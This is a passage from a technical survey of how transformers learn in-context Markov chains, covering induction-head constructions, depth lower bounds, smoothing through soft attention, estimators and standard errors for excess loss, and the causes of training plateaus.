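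Rajaraman and colleagues, in *Transformers on Markov Data*, write down explicit weights for this network. One layer can't copy the procedure, because when it compares positions, each vector still holds only its own token and not the predecessor. They also prove a more general limit for one-layer transformers that have to match two-token contexts. The proof uses sequences of the form

$$2\;x_1\;y_1\;2\;x_2\;y_2\;\dots\;2\;1,$$

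where the x's and y's are two strings of bits. After the context 2 1, the token 1 has a nonzero frequency only if both strings have a 1 in the same place. Suppose two people hold one string each and want to find out whether this is so. A classic theorem shows that they must exchange at least as many bits as one string contains. But by running a one-layer transformer together, each on their own part of the input, they could settle the question with few messages. If the transformer has H heads, vectors of length d and p bits per number, this is possible only when

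$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge n/3.$$

For a million tokens and 20 bits per number, d + 2H must be at least about 16,700. For 1,024 tokens and 10 bits, one head and vectors of length 32 satisfy the inequality, so at that length the theorem excludes only very narrow networks.

### Matching k tokens

For order 2, the context at the end of the sequence is c a. It occurred once before, at positions 4 and 5, followed by b at position 6. The first layer needs two heads, one that copies the token one place back and one that copies the token two places back. The second layer then adds β to a position's attention score for each copied token that matches the context. Position 6 gets 2β and positions with only one match get β, so with a large β almost all the weight goes to position 6.

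The same design works for order k with k heads in the first layer. The second layer becomes an order-k induction head, whose attention is highest at exactly the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current k-token context. Edelman and colleagues had found that single-head models did no better than order-1 prediction on higher-order chains, which suggested that the number of heads must grow with k.

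Extra layers can replace the extra heads. In the first layer, each position combines its vector with the one before it. The second layer reaches two places back, the third four, and so on, so the number of tokens each vector covers doubles with every layer. Rajaraman and colleagues state that $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers with one head each suffice in an attention-only transformer, which has no feedforward parts or normalisation.

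That count seems to be one too low. It includes the layers needed to gather k + 1 tokens but not the one needed for matching. For k = 1 the formula gives one layer, although the paper's own order-1 construction has two. For k = 6 it gives three layers, which contradicts a lower bound in the same paper. With the extra layer, the two results agree.

### What layer normalisation contributes

A standard transformer needs only three layers with one head each, whatever the order of the Markov source. The construction of Rajaraman and colleagues encodes the whole context as a vector with S entries, one for each token of the alphabet. It gives the most recent token a weight of 1, the one before it a weight of 3, then 9, and so on, and each entry is the sum of the weights for its token. With entries for a, b and c, the context c a becomes (1, 0, 3) and the context a a becomes (4, 0, 0). Different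 contexts give different vectors, because no two ways of distributing the powers of 3 among the entries give the same sums. Attention can produce these weights, up to a common factor, if the score rises by ln 3 with each step back.

Comparing the vectors is harder. Attention scores are dot products, which can be large because the vectors are long, even if they are not equal. The vector for c a, (1, 0, 3), has a dot product of 10 with itself but 12 with (0, 0, 4), the vector for c c. A head meant to match c a would therefore give more weight to positions that follow c c.

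Layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, removes the problem. If the network also stores a copy of the vector with the opposite sign, the mean is zero and the division rescales the vector to a fixed length, so the dot product depends only on direction. It is 1 for a true match and 0.95 for c c, and a large enough multiplier widens that gap enough to strongly favour the true match.

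The first layer computes this summary for the k tokens ending at each position. The second computes it for the k tokens just before each position. The third compares the first layer's summary at the end of the sequence with the second layer's summary at each earlier position, and averages the tokens at the positions where the two match.

### Lower bounds and experiments

How few layers could an attention-only transformer manage with? Rajaraman and colleagues answer this under an assumption: in every layer except the last, the attention weights depend only on positions, not on which tokens stand there. The copying heads above have this property. With $H_\ell$ heads in layer ℓ, the last of L layers cannot be an order-k induction head if

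$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}(H_\ell+1)\le k-2.$$

Under the assumption, each vector is a fixed linear combination of the earlier tokens. Each layer can multiply the number of independent combinations by at most $H_\ell+1$. If there are too few combinations, a wrong match scores at least as high as the right one in some context. Two layers with one head each therefore fail at order 4 and above, and three such layers fail at order 6 and above. A two-layer model needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer, so the construction with k heads is close to the minimum.

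The result assumes that attention does not depend on the tokens and that the network uses an induction head to compute the conditional k-gram model, but a network might violate either assumption. As evidence for the first, Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on order-1 chains and found that its first-layer attention hardly changed from one sequence to another. At orders 2 and 3 it varied somewhat more, which they attribute to limited training.

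Rajaraman and colleagues also trained standard transformers with one head per layer on two-token sources, drawing a new source for each sequence. Averaged over three runs, the two-layer model came close to the optimal test loss for orders up to 4, and the three-layer model for orders up to 8, the highest they tried. If the assumption holds, these orders are beyond the limits of attention-only models with two and three layers respectively, so the normalisation and feedforward parts probably matter in practice as well as in the proofs. The earlier failures with a single head seem to result from the simplified architecture or from training that ended too soon. Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their models needed long training.

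### Two attention layers with one head

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the three layers to two. A simple way is to give the first layer two heads, which compute the two summaries at the same time. The main result needs only one head in that layer, because the feedforward part between the attention layers calculates one summary from the other.

At the end of the example sequence, the attention layer summarises the two tokens before the last one, b c, as (0, 3, 1). The network needs the summary of the last two tokens, c a, so it has to drop b, move c one place back and add a. The oldest token always has more weight than all the newer ones together, so the network can isolate b by subtracting a threshold and setting negative values to zero. Multiplying the summary by 3 gives (0, 9, 3). Subtracting 9 to remove b gives (0, 0, 3), and adding 1 for the final a gives (1, 0, 3).

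The improved construction reduces the number of attention layers from three to two, with one head in each, for every Markov order. Vector length and numerical precision stay the same. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and sequences of length 1,024, the parameter count falls from about 125,000 to 101,000. However, the feedforward network becomes deeper, with three layers, or two if the second attention layer also normalises the vectors it compares. The two-layer construction is therefore not the same as two ordinary transformer blocks.

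Trained models show some signs of this design. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on order-3 chains, first-layer attention increased with distance from one to three places back and was close to zero beyond that, as the construction predicts. Their models had an ordinary feedforward part, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the two-layer model could have handled chains above order 4.

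### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

All of these constructions are designed to output raw frequencies, so they need smoothing to be near-optimal on short sequences. In the example, the conditional 2-gram model gives b a probability of 1 after c a, based on a single case.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that the two-layer circuit with k copying heads can do better if its attention is less sharp. Let $m_s$ be the number of places, from 0 to k, at which the k tokens before position s agree with the last k tokens. The circuit then gives token a the probability

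$$q(a)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/S+\sum_s e^{\beta m_s}\,\mathbf 1[x_s=a]}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_s e^{\beta m_s}},$$

where the sums run over all positions with k tokens before them. The general version allows a different β for each of the k places. The terms with κ require a beginning-of-sequence token, a special token in front of every sequence. It receives the same attention score κ whatever the sequence contains and spreads its weight evenly over the alphabet.

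In the example with k = 2, one position matches c a fully, three match only the a, and six match neither token.

| Setting | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, all positions count equally | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| β = 2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| β = 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| β → ∞, exact counting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| β → ∞ with a beginning-of-sequence token, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

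The last row is add-1 smoothing, which requires κ to grow with β. Setting κ = kβ + ln(αS) gives the beginning-of-sequence token as much weight as αS exact matches, which produces add-α smoothing for any α.

Without that token, a finite β smooths by also using data from similar contexts. This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes the next-token frequencies after contexts of every length from 0 to k. At β = 2 in the example, the weights are 12% for single-token frequencies, 39% for one-token matches and 49% for the full context. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing fixes the weights in advance, but here they depend on how often each kind of match occurs in the sequence. The circuit also counts matches that skip a token, such as contexts that share only the older c. If the full context has never occurred, its weight is zero and the prediction relies on the shorter matches. This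 is similar to Katz back-off, another classical method, which uses the longest context with any data.

### How the trained models compared

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues compared the excess loss of three models on order-2 chains with five tokens: the circuit with hand-set weights, a simplified transformer trained from scratch, and a standard two-layer transformer.

With independent rows and no beginning-of-sequence token, the hand-set circuit with β = 100 had the same high loss on short sequences as exact counting. Choosing β according to the sequence length brought it close to the Bayes predictor. The paper's approximate formula gives a β of about 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,024, since exact matches are more reliable when there are more of them. Trained transformers reached a similar loss with the same kind of soft attention. With a beginning-of-sequence token, even the circuit with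 β = 100 was close to the Bayes predictor, and so were the trained models at all positions. The pseudo-counts in this version don't need to change with length, which may be why it works evenly across positions.

On the hierarchical sources, where rows for related contexts resemble each other, all three kinds of model had almost the same loss, well below that of add-α smoothing with any fixed α tested. The hand-set circuit reached this loss with only two trainable numbers, one β for each position in the context. Training gave the more recent token the larger β, which makes sense because contexts that share their most recent token have the same parent row. The gap between the models' loss and the Bayes-optimal loss on these sources remains unknown.

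The attention weights support the explanation. In the trained models, the first layer copied tokens from one and two places back. On the hierarchical sources, the second layer spread its attention over full and partial matches. On independent rows with a beginning-of-sequence token, the second layer attended to exact matches and to that token, as in add-α smoothing.

If the order of the source is also unknown, the Bayes predictor needs the counts for every context, not just the current one. *In-Context Occam's Razor* constructs a two-layer network that outputs the frequencies after every token, using S heads in the second layer, where S is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Extending this to order k takes $S^k$ heads, or 1,000 for ten tokens at order 3. This is only an upper bound, since a construction with fewer heads may exist.

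### What an existence proof leaves open

Even when a theorem proves that suitable weights exist, they may require numbers that no real network handles well. In the constructions that pack the context into a single vector, the most recent token has the smallest weight. For a two-token source of order 8, the context of eight 0s and the context that differs only in its last token have normalised vectors with a dot product of 0.99999995. To give the right context 99 times the attention of the wrong one, the network has to multiply the dot products by about 100 million. 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so rounding alone could hide the difference. Both papers give the requirement as roughly log n + k bits per parameter, so a higher order requires more precision instead of more layers. The three-layer models that succeeded at order 8 may have found a rougher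 method.

The stated error of order 1/n is also in the probabilities, not in the cross-entropy. It is harmless for a token with a probability of 0.3, but a token that has never followed the current context may have a correct smoothed probability of about 1/n, which the error could reduce to zero. The two papers on raw counts also let the last layer output frequencies directly, whereas a standard model applies softmax. To produce the same probabilities with softmax, the network would first have to approximate a logarithm.

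The length of the vectors can be a limit too. For ten tokens and order 8, the constructions compare as follows.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | 2 | 8, then 1 | 109 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, attention only | 5, including the matching layer | 1 | at most 186 |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, with layer normalisation | 3 | 1 | 63 |
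| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, with two heads | 2 | 2, then 1 | 63 |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can*, main result | 2 | 1 | 63 |

These lengths are modest, but they grow linearly with the size of the alphabet because each token has its own entry. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula 6S + 3 gives vectors with about 300,000 entries, far more than real language models use. A practical model with that vocabulary would have to represent tokens more compactly, and the proofs don't cover that case.

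Even when a construction shows that the architecture can compute the optimal predictor, training may not find it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves convergence only for order 1, in a reduced network where most parts are already set correctly. To test the architecture separately from training, an experimenter can put the constructed weights into the network and measure its loss on the test sequences, as D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues did. If that loss is near the optimum and the trained model's is not, the architecture isn't what limits the trained model.

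## Measuring the gap from samples

On the running example, a perfect model's loss on a single token is anywhere from 0.22 to 1.61 nats, while the excess loss of a good model may be below a thousandth of a nat. Whether a test can detect such an excess depends on how the experimenter computes it. The steps are:

1. Fix the weights and generate test sequences from a random stream that training never used. For a fixed source, start each sequence in the stationary distribution over contexts.
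2. Choose the reference. For a fixed source this is the true rows. If every sequence has a new source, add the Bayes predictor.
3. Choose an estimator: the average loss minus the entropy rate, the average log ratio between the true and predicted probabilities, or the exact KL divergence at each position. The exact divergence is the best choice whenever the true rows and the model's full predictions are available.
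4. Calculate the standard error from the variation between whole sequences, not between tokens.
5. Repeat the measurement for other training seeds, and look at sources and positions separately.
6. Run the true rows through the same scoring code. Their average loss should match the entropy rate to within the standard error.

### Average loss minus the entropy rate

This is the simplest estimator, and the only one a reader can apply to a published loss. Its standard error depends on the variance of a single loss, $\gamma_0$, and on the covariances $\gamma_j$ between losses j positions apart. For n test tokens,

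$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big(\gamma_0+2\sum_{j\ge 1}\gamma_j\Big).$$

A perfect model of the running example has a loss of 0.693 nats at 61.5% of positions, 0.223 at 30.8% and 1.609 at 7.7%. The variance is $\gamma_0=0.127$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.36 nats. Neighbouring losses are negatively correlated. The highest loss occurs only when a 1 follows a 1, and the token after that is then easier to predict than average. The first covariance is −0.0191, and each further step multiplies it by −0.3, the chain's second eigenvalue. The covariances therefore add up to −0.0191/1.3 = −0.0147, and

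$$0.127 - 2\times 0.0147 = 0.098.$$

The standard deviation per token is the square root of 0.098, or about 0.31 nats. Reaching a standard error of 0.0003 nats takes 0.098/0.0003², or about 1.1 million tokens. Ignoring the correlation would raise the estimate to 1.4 million.

Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012), in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths*, call this long-run variance the varentropy rate. They prove that it is finite for every stationary ergodic Markov chain with finitely many states, and that a perfect predictor's total loss over a long sequence is approximately normally distributed. They warn that it is generally not the average of the variances within the rows, which would be 0.118 here. In a chain where a leads to b or c with probability ½ each, and both lead back to a, a perfect model's losses alternate between 0.693 and 0. A single loss then has a variance of 0.120,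 but the total over any given even number of tokens is always the same, so the varentropy rate is zero.

Correlation between losses can also make the noise much worse. Consider a source with four tokens and two regimes. In one regime it chooses between 0 and 1 by fair coin tosses, in the other it alternates between 2 and 3, and it changes regime with probability 0.001 at each step. If the losses were independent, the standard error of the average loss over n tokens would be 0.42/√n nats. It is actually about 11/√n, because the average depends on how much of the sample falls in each regime. With a million tokens the standard error is 0.011 nats, but an experimenter who treated the tokens as independent would report 0.0004.

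Feder and Urbanke first average within each test sequence. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those averages divided by the square root of the number of sequences, however correlated the tokens within a sequence are. An experimenter with only one long sequence can cut it into blocks, but the blocks have to be much longer than the mixing time.

### Scoring the model and the true rows on the same tokens

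Most of the noise in the average loss comes from the source. When an improbable token occurs, a good model and the true rows both have a high loss, so subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. The estimate is the average log ratio

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ln\frac{p(x_{t+1}\mid c_t)}{q(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the context at position t.

Suppose a model of the running example predicts a 0 after a 0 with probability 0.52, where the true probability is 0.50, and is otherwise perfect. After a 0, the log ratio is −0.039 if another 0 follows and +0.041 if a 1 follows. These nearly cancel, averaging 0.0008. Since 0s make up 61.5% of the contexts, the excess loss is 0.0005 nats per token. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 0.031 per token, a tenth of the loss's standard deviation, so pairing cuts the number of tokens needed by a factor of about one hundred.

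For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the average squared relative error in the probabilities, and the variance of the log ratio is about equal to that average, so the variance is roughly twice the excess loss. With pairing, measuring an excess of E nats to within 10% takes about 200/E tokens, or 400,000 in this example. Pairing reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of 0.098/(2E), which is about 1 when the excess is 0.05 nats and grows as the model improves.

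Pairing helps at least as much when each sequence comes from a new source, because some sources are much harder to predict than others. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, on 256 sequences from sources that shared a base distribution, the Bayes predictor's excess loss after 1,024 tokens was 0.579 bits (standard error 0.040). The gap between the eight-layer transformer and the Bayes predictor on the same sequences was 0.0016 bits (standard error 0.0013). Measuring the gap this precisely on separate sets of sequences would have taken many hundreds of times as many sequences.

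Pairing also makes the starting distribution less critical. If the test sequences visit contexts in the wrong proportions, the estimate weights them wrongly, but its expected value still can't be negative.

### The exact divergence at each position

The log ratio is still noisy because it uses only the token that happened to come next. The experimenter has the whole true row, and the model outputs its whole prediction, so the sum over all possible next tokens is available:

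$$\sum_a p(a\mid c_t)\ln\frac{p(a\mid c_t)}{q(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}.$$

Replacing a random quantity with its average given what is already known is called Rao–Blackwellization. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves that the resulting estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the average log ratio. The running time is of the same order, because the network's last layer already does more computation for each possible token than this sum does.

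They tested it on two versions of the older language model GPT-2, one of which they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one sampled text per prompt, the estimated divergence was around 6.76, and its standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. The gain was modest because the divergence differed between texts. On a small Markov source the gain can be much larger. The model that predicts 0.52 has a divergence of 0.0008 after every 0 and zero after every 1, so the only remaining noise comes from how often 0 occurs.

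| Estimator | Standard deviation per token (nats) | Tokens for a standard error of 0.00005 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus the entropy rate | 0.31 | 38 million |
| Average log ratio on the same tokens | 0.031 | 390,000 |
| Exact divergence at sampled positions | 0.0003 | about 30 |
| Exact divergence with stationary weights | 0 | none |

The last row applies if the model's prediction depends only on the context. The experimenter can then compute the gap without sampling, by reading one prediction per context and averaging the divergences, weighted by the stationary distribution.

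Amini and colleagues also tested a popular estimator, proposed by John Schulman in 2020, that needs only the probabilities of the sampled text. It adds q/p − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero, and the result is never negative. In their test, its estimates averaged 6.28, below the true value of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the noise to rare texts for which q/p was extremely large and the bias to numerical instability.

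The shortcut also underestimates the gap on Markov sources with forbidden transitions. Its added term averages to zero only if the model assigns no probability to tokens that can't occur, and a softmax always assigns them some. In the earlier case, where b always leads to a and the model assigns this transition a probability of 0.99, the shortcut gives ln(1/0.99) + 0.99 − 1, or 0.00005 nats, instead of the true 0.010.

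### Reading transition rows off a transformer

A transformer's prediction can depend on tokens before the context, so an experimenter can take several positions from sampled sequences for each context, calculate the divergence at each position, average the divergences, and then apply the stationary weights. Averaging the predictions first would hide errors like those of the earlier model, which gave 0 a probability of 0.9 after half of all 1s and 0.7 after the rest.

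The positions should come from sequences sampled from the source. Appending the desired context to an unrelated sequence may create a transition that the source rarely or never makes, and the model's predictions after such a transition are weak evidence of its ordinary loss.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) used a protocol of this kind to follow training. They use "Bayes-filtered" for a transformer trained on sequences from sources drawn from a prior. In this case, the sources were Markov chains over ten tokens. Every 200 training steps, they gave the model a sequence of length 400 ending in each token in turn, took its next-token prediction as that token's row of the transition matrix, and calculated the KL divergence from the true row. They weighted the rows by the stationary distribution and averaged the results over ten chains, taken either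 from the training pool or fresh from the prior.

The source has 90 free parameters, so by the earlier approximation even the Bayes predictor for new chains has an excess of about 90/800, or 0.11 nats, after 400 tokens. A reading of 0.11 on fresh chains is therefore about as good as possible, but a model that has memorised a small training pool could get close to zero on chains from that pool. Without a reference for the same sequences, the reading can be used to track progress during training but not to tell how close the model is to the optimum. Aswadi and colleagues use it only to monitor training, and none of their reported figures depends on it.

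The main results use transition matrices estimated from text that the model generates. After an 8-token prompt, the model generates 400 more tokens, and the transition counts, with add-one smoothing, give the rows of the matrix. Repeating this 128 times per prompt serves its purpose of showing which chains are plausible under the model. The method would be poor for measuring a small excess loss, because 400 tokens from a perfect copy of the source would also give rows that are off by about 0.1 nats.

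### Which numbers to report

The gap to Bayes on pairs of independent chains with fixed labels peaks well before the end of the sequence, as it does with hidden labels. In the two training runs of Feder and Urbanke's four-layer models, it peaked at 0.044 and 0.049 bits, both after 16 tokens. The two-layer model's gap reached 0.124 bits after 32 tokens, and in a separate test over the full prior it totaled 7.2 bits over 1,024 predictions. A curve of excess loss by position shows all of this, as does the total when reported with the number of predictions.

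The same curves also show how many tokens each predictor needs to reach a given excess loss. For one group of sources, the Bayes predictor reached 0.1 bits after 725 tokens and the two-layer transformer after 862. In six of twelve such comparisons, both predictors reached the target at the same tested length. In the other six, they differed by one step of the grid, just under 20%, which was within the uncertainty. This measure is easy to understand, but where a curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss can change the token count a lot.

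Results should be reported separately for each training seed, because the standard error over test sequences measures only the variation from the choice of test sequences. Feder and Urbanke's longer-trained four-layer runs on hidden labels differ by a factor of two, and that difference is nearly 40 times its standard error. Aswadi and colleagues trained their models with one seed, so the variation between seeds is unknown for their results.

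On the sources with a common base distribution, the Bayes predictor's excess loss after 1,024 tokens ranged from 0.027 bits (all rows identical) to 0.579 bits (most concentrated rows). An average over these settings would mostly reflect the hardest ones, so the spread over sources matters too. More tokens per sequence can't reduce the uncertainty from testing few sources, so a report should give both the number of sources and the number of tokens.

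Comparing the gap with the differences between the lower-order optima $H_0$, $H_1$ and so on shows whether it is large or small. In the running example, context lowers the best possible loss by 0.047 nats, so an excess of 0.0005 nats means the model has missed about 1% of the available improvement. On a source where context saves only 0.001 nats, the same excess would be half of the available improvement. Plotting the optima as horizontal lines on the loss curve also shows whether the standard error is small enough to distinguish one order from the next. If every sequence has a new source, the experimenter calculates each optimum for every test source and averages over the sources.

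### Why a measured gap can be negative

The most common reason for a negative estimate of the excess is chance. The model that predicts 0.52 has a true excess of 0.0005 nats, but its average loss would still be below the entropy rate in about 5% of tests on a million tokens and about 31% of tests on 100,000 tokens. If the excess were estimated with the log ratio instead, a negative result on 100,000 tokens would be five standard errors from the truth. Negative estimates should stay in the results, because replacing them with zero would bias an average over models or sources upwards.

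In Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment, the exact calculation revealed a gap that the paired losses were too noisy to show. For the model trained on uniformly distributed biases, the paired gap to Bayes over 256 predictions was −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. They also calculated the divergence between the two predictors' predicted distributions, which has the same expected value as the paired gap when the test coins come from the training prior. It averaged 0.000012 bits per prediction, or about 0.003 bits in total, with a standard error of 0.0001.

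The true gap to Bayes can also be negative on part of a test set. Feder and Urbanke trained a two-layer model on a mixture of three families and summed its gap over the first four predictions. In one run the gap was −0.027 bits on the family with independent rows, three standard errors below zero, and +0.105 bits on the family with a common base distribution. The average over all three was +0.034 bits. The model gave too much weight to the family with independent rows, which lowered its loss on that family but raised it by more elsewhere.

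The gap can also be negative when the reference is approximate. Aswadi and colleagues draw the first token of each sequence from the stationary distribution, so that token carries some information about the chain. Their reference predictors ignore this information to keep the formulas simple. They note that the omission matters for 8-token prompts, where the first token is one of eight pieces of evidence. A model that used this information could have a lower loss than the reference without beating the real Bayes predictor.

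If none of this explains a result several standard errors below zero, something is probably wrong with the test, and comparing the three estimators helps to find it. If the average loss is below the entropy rate but the log ratio is positive, the error is likely to be in the calculated entropy rate, the units or the starting distribution. The log ratio doesn't use the entropy rate or the starting distribution, and a units mismatch in it would usually be obvious. If the log ratio is clearly negative too, the tokens may not come from the stated rows, the test sequences may have been in the training data, or the model's probabilities may sum to more than 1. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test loss also lowers the estimate. Feder and Urbanke always use the final checkpoint, and they use a separate script to check that the probabilities sum to 1 and that each prediction uses only earlier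 tokens.

The exact divergence is especially good for detecting a model that has access to the token it must predict, for example through a faulty attention mask. If such a model gives that token a probability of 0.99 every time, its average loss on the running example is 0.010 nats, apparently 0.609 below the minimum. Its exact divergence after a 0 is 1.61 nats, because the true distribution there is a fair coin toss and the model's 0.99 is very far from it.

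## Interpreting a loss that stops above the optimum

When a training curve flattens above the entropy rate, the loss at that point is often the best clue to the cause. Transformers trained on Markov sources tend to plateau, sometimes permanently, at the loss of a predictor that uses too little context. The first step is therefore to compare the plateau with the order-j optima $H_0$, $H_1$ and so on. The second is to alter older tokens and see whether the model's predictions change.

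### Checking the level, then the predictions

On the running example, a loss of 0.666 nats points to a unigram model and 0.619 to the true rows. A test on 10,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.003 nats, which is enough to tell them apart. But very different models can have the same loss:

| Model | Loss (nats) | Probability of a 1 after a 0 | Probability of a 1 after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
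| Unigram | 0.666 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Overconfident after a 1 | 0.666 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| True rows | 0.619 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The second model has learned to use context, but its predictions change too much with it. Changing the last token from 0 to 1 distinguishes it from the unigram model, because only the second model's prediction changes.

For higher orders on a fixed source, the experimenter can compare the model's predictions on pairs of sampled sequences that end in the same j tokens but differ before that. If the model uses only the last j tokens, the predictions agree. The smallest j for which this holds is the length of context that the model uses. On the order-2 switching chain, where $H_0$ and $H_1$ are equal, a plateau at 0.693 nats shows that the model hasn't learned to use the second token back, but not whether it ignores the last token or makes the best use of it.

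With fresh sources, every earlier token is evidence about the transition rows, so changing one can alter even a good model's predictions. Shuffling the earlier tokens while keeping the last k in place is more informative. In the sequence `a b a c a b b a a b c a`, a model that counts single tokens gives `a`, `b` and `c` probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and shuffling doesn't change them. A model that counts transitions gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 for the original order and usually different probabilities after a shuffle.

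The reference levels on fresh sources should come from predictors given the same sequences as the model. With a vocabulary of five tokens and order 2, a 32-token sequence contains each of the 25 contexts only about once, so even an ideal order-2 predictor has a loss far above $H_2$.

### How tied weights trap a one-layer model

Makkuva and colleagues analysed the loss of a one-layer, single-head transformer without layer normalisation on fixed two-token chains. They first prove that, for every such chain, some weights make the loss equal the entropy rate. The network can achieve this by bypassing attention and passing the current token directly to the output. In the running example, the score for a 1 must be 0 when the current token is 0 and −1.39 when it is 1.

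Whether training finds such weights depends on weight tying, a common way to save parameters. In a model with tied weights, the vectors that represent the input tokens also score the output tokens. The effect is easiest to see on the direct route from the current token to the output, leaving out positions. Let e be the input vector of 1 minus that of 0, and let a be the output vector. The score for a 1 is then

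$$b + w\,x_n,\qquad w=\langle a,e\rangle,$$

where $x_n$ is the current token and b is a constant. With tied weights, a = e, so w is the squared length of e and can't be negative. On this route, a 1 in the input can only make another 1 more likely. The running example requires the opposite, because a 1 follows a 1 with probability 0.2 and follows a 0 with probability 0.5.

Suppose training has reached e = 0, with b set so that the model always gives a 1 its long-run frequency. If the chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability u and from 1 to 0 with probability v, a small w changes the loss by about

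$$\pi_0\pi_1\,(u+v-1)\,w.$$

In the running example this is 0.071w. A positive w therefore increases the loss, and weight tying prevents w from being negative. Makkuva and colleagues prove that when u + v > 1, the full model, with all its other weights, also has a local minimum of this kind, with loss $H_0$, where no small change of weights lowers the loss. A better solution exists even with tied weights, because the feed-forward part can reverse the sign, but the gradient at the bad minimum doesn't point towards it. On the chain with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, u + v is below 1, so the sign changes and a small positive w lowers the loss by 0.12w.

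Their experiments agree with this. On the running example with tied weights, the output vector shrank to a length of about 0.01, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the constant b. It was about −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.4 for a 1 at every position. The loss settled at $H_0$. On the 0.2 and 0.3 chain, the same model reached the entropy rate. (The theorem proves only that the bad minimum exists. That training often ends there is an experimental finding.)

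Untying the weights allows w to be negative. The gradient is still zero where a and e are both zero, because changing only one of them leaves w at zero. But changing both in opposite directions lowers the loss, so the former minimum is now a saddle point. On the running example, the untied models' loss reached the entropy rate.

The loss also fell to the entropy rate in models with two or more layers, with weights tied or untied, after pausing at $H_0$. Makkuva and colleagues do not explain why. These results make untying the weights and adding a layer the obvious first things to try for a one-layer model stuck at 0.666 nats on this chain.

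### Stages of training on fresh sources

Edelman and colleagues found a similar pause when every sequence comes from a new chain. Their two-layer, attention-only transformer started with uniform predictions. Its loss soon dropped to that of a predictor that counts single tokens in the sequence, stayed near that level for a long time, and then dropped again to nearly the Bayes predictor's loss. In one-layer models, the loss never dropped a second time.

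A matching loss could be a coincidence, so the model's predictions were also compared with those of each simple strategy, using KL divergence. During the plateau, the predictions were closest to the unigram strategy's. Around the second drop in loss, their divergence from the order-1 strategy fell while their divergence from the unigram strategy rose. The attention weights also changed, and by the end of training the two layers formed an induction head.

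With order-2 sources and three heads per layer, the model went through four stages: uniform, unigram, order 1 and order 2.

Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that token frequencies carried no useful information. The transformers then learned much faster, even when tested on the original chains, which suggests that the unigram solution causes some of the delay in learning. Their analysis of a simplified model gives a possible mechanism. At first, the gradient in the first layer favours the current position and contains no useful information about looking one token back. That information appears only after the second layer has begun to match tokens.

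### Why the gradient nearly vanishes at lower orders

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, give a more general explanation. They start from the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a single weight θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\sum_a \big(q(a)-p(a)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ln q(a)}{\partial\theta}.$$

Here p is the true next-token distribution and q is the model's. The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the prediction's sensitivity to the weight. If the sensitivity depends only on the source and the last j tokens, we can average the errors over all older tokens first. For a model that makes the best order-j prediction, these averaged errors are zero, so the gradient is zero too, even though the model is wrong in most individual contexts.

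The order-2 switching chain is an example of this cancellation. When the last token is 0, the true probability of another 0 is 0.2 if the token before it was 0, and 0.8 if it was 1. A model that predicts 0.5 is too high by 0.3 in the first case and too low by 0.3 in the second. The two cases are equally common, so changing a weight can lower the loss only if it shifts the two predictions by different amounts.

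At a lower-order solution, the weights that could use more distant tokens have no effect. Varre and colleagues construct the order-j solution from the two-layer circuit with one copying head per distance by switching off the heads for distances greater than j. Each of these heads outputs zero, and the second layer does not use its output. Changing only one of these two settings leaves the model's output unchanged, just as changing only a or only e does in the untied one-layer model.

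With real sequences and finite weights, the cancellation is only approximate. If c is the scale of the attention weights and n the sequence length, the size of the gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{order-}j\text{ row}-\text{estimate from counts}\|^2 + n\sqrt c\,e^{-c}.$$

The first term comes from estimating rows from a finite sequence, and the second from attention to the wrong positions. Varre and colleagues state that the first error falls exponentially with n. That rate seems too fast, because the average squared error of a frequency estimate falls only in proportion to 1/n. Their conclusion still holds, because the whole expression falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ when c is proportional to n.

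Lower-order solutions are therefore nearly stationary points, where gradient descent moves very slowly. The theorem doesn't show that they are local minima or how long training stays near them. It also assumes a simplified architecture and no regularisation.

In their experiment on order-2 sources with a five-token vocabulary and 32-token sequences, both first-layer heads at first spread their attention evenly. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one was redundant. The second head later shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss dropped again. Training took 16,384 iterations. On order-3 sources, the plateaus matched the losses of the lower-order counting predictors.

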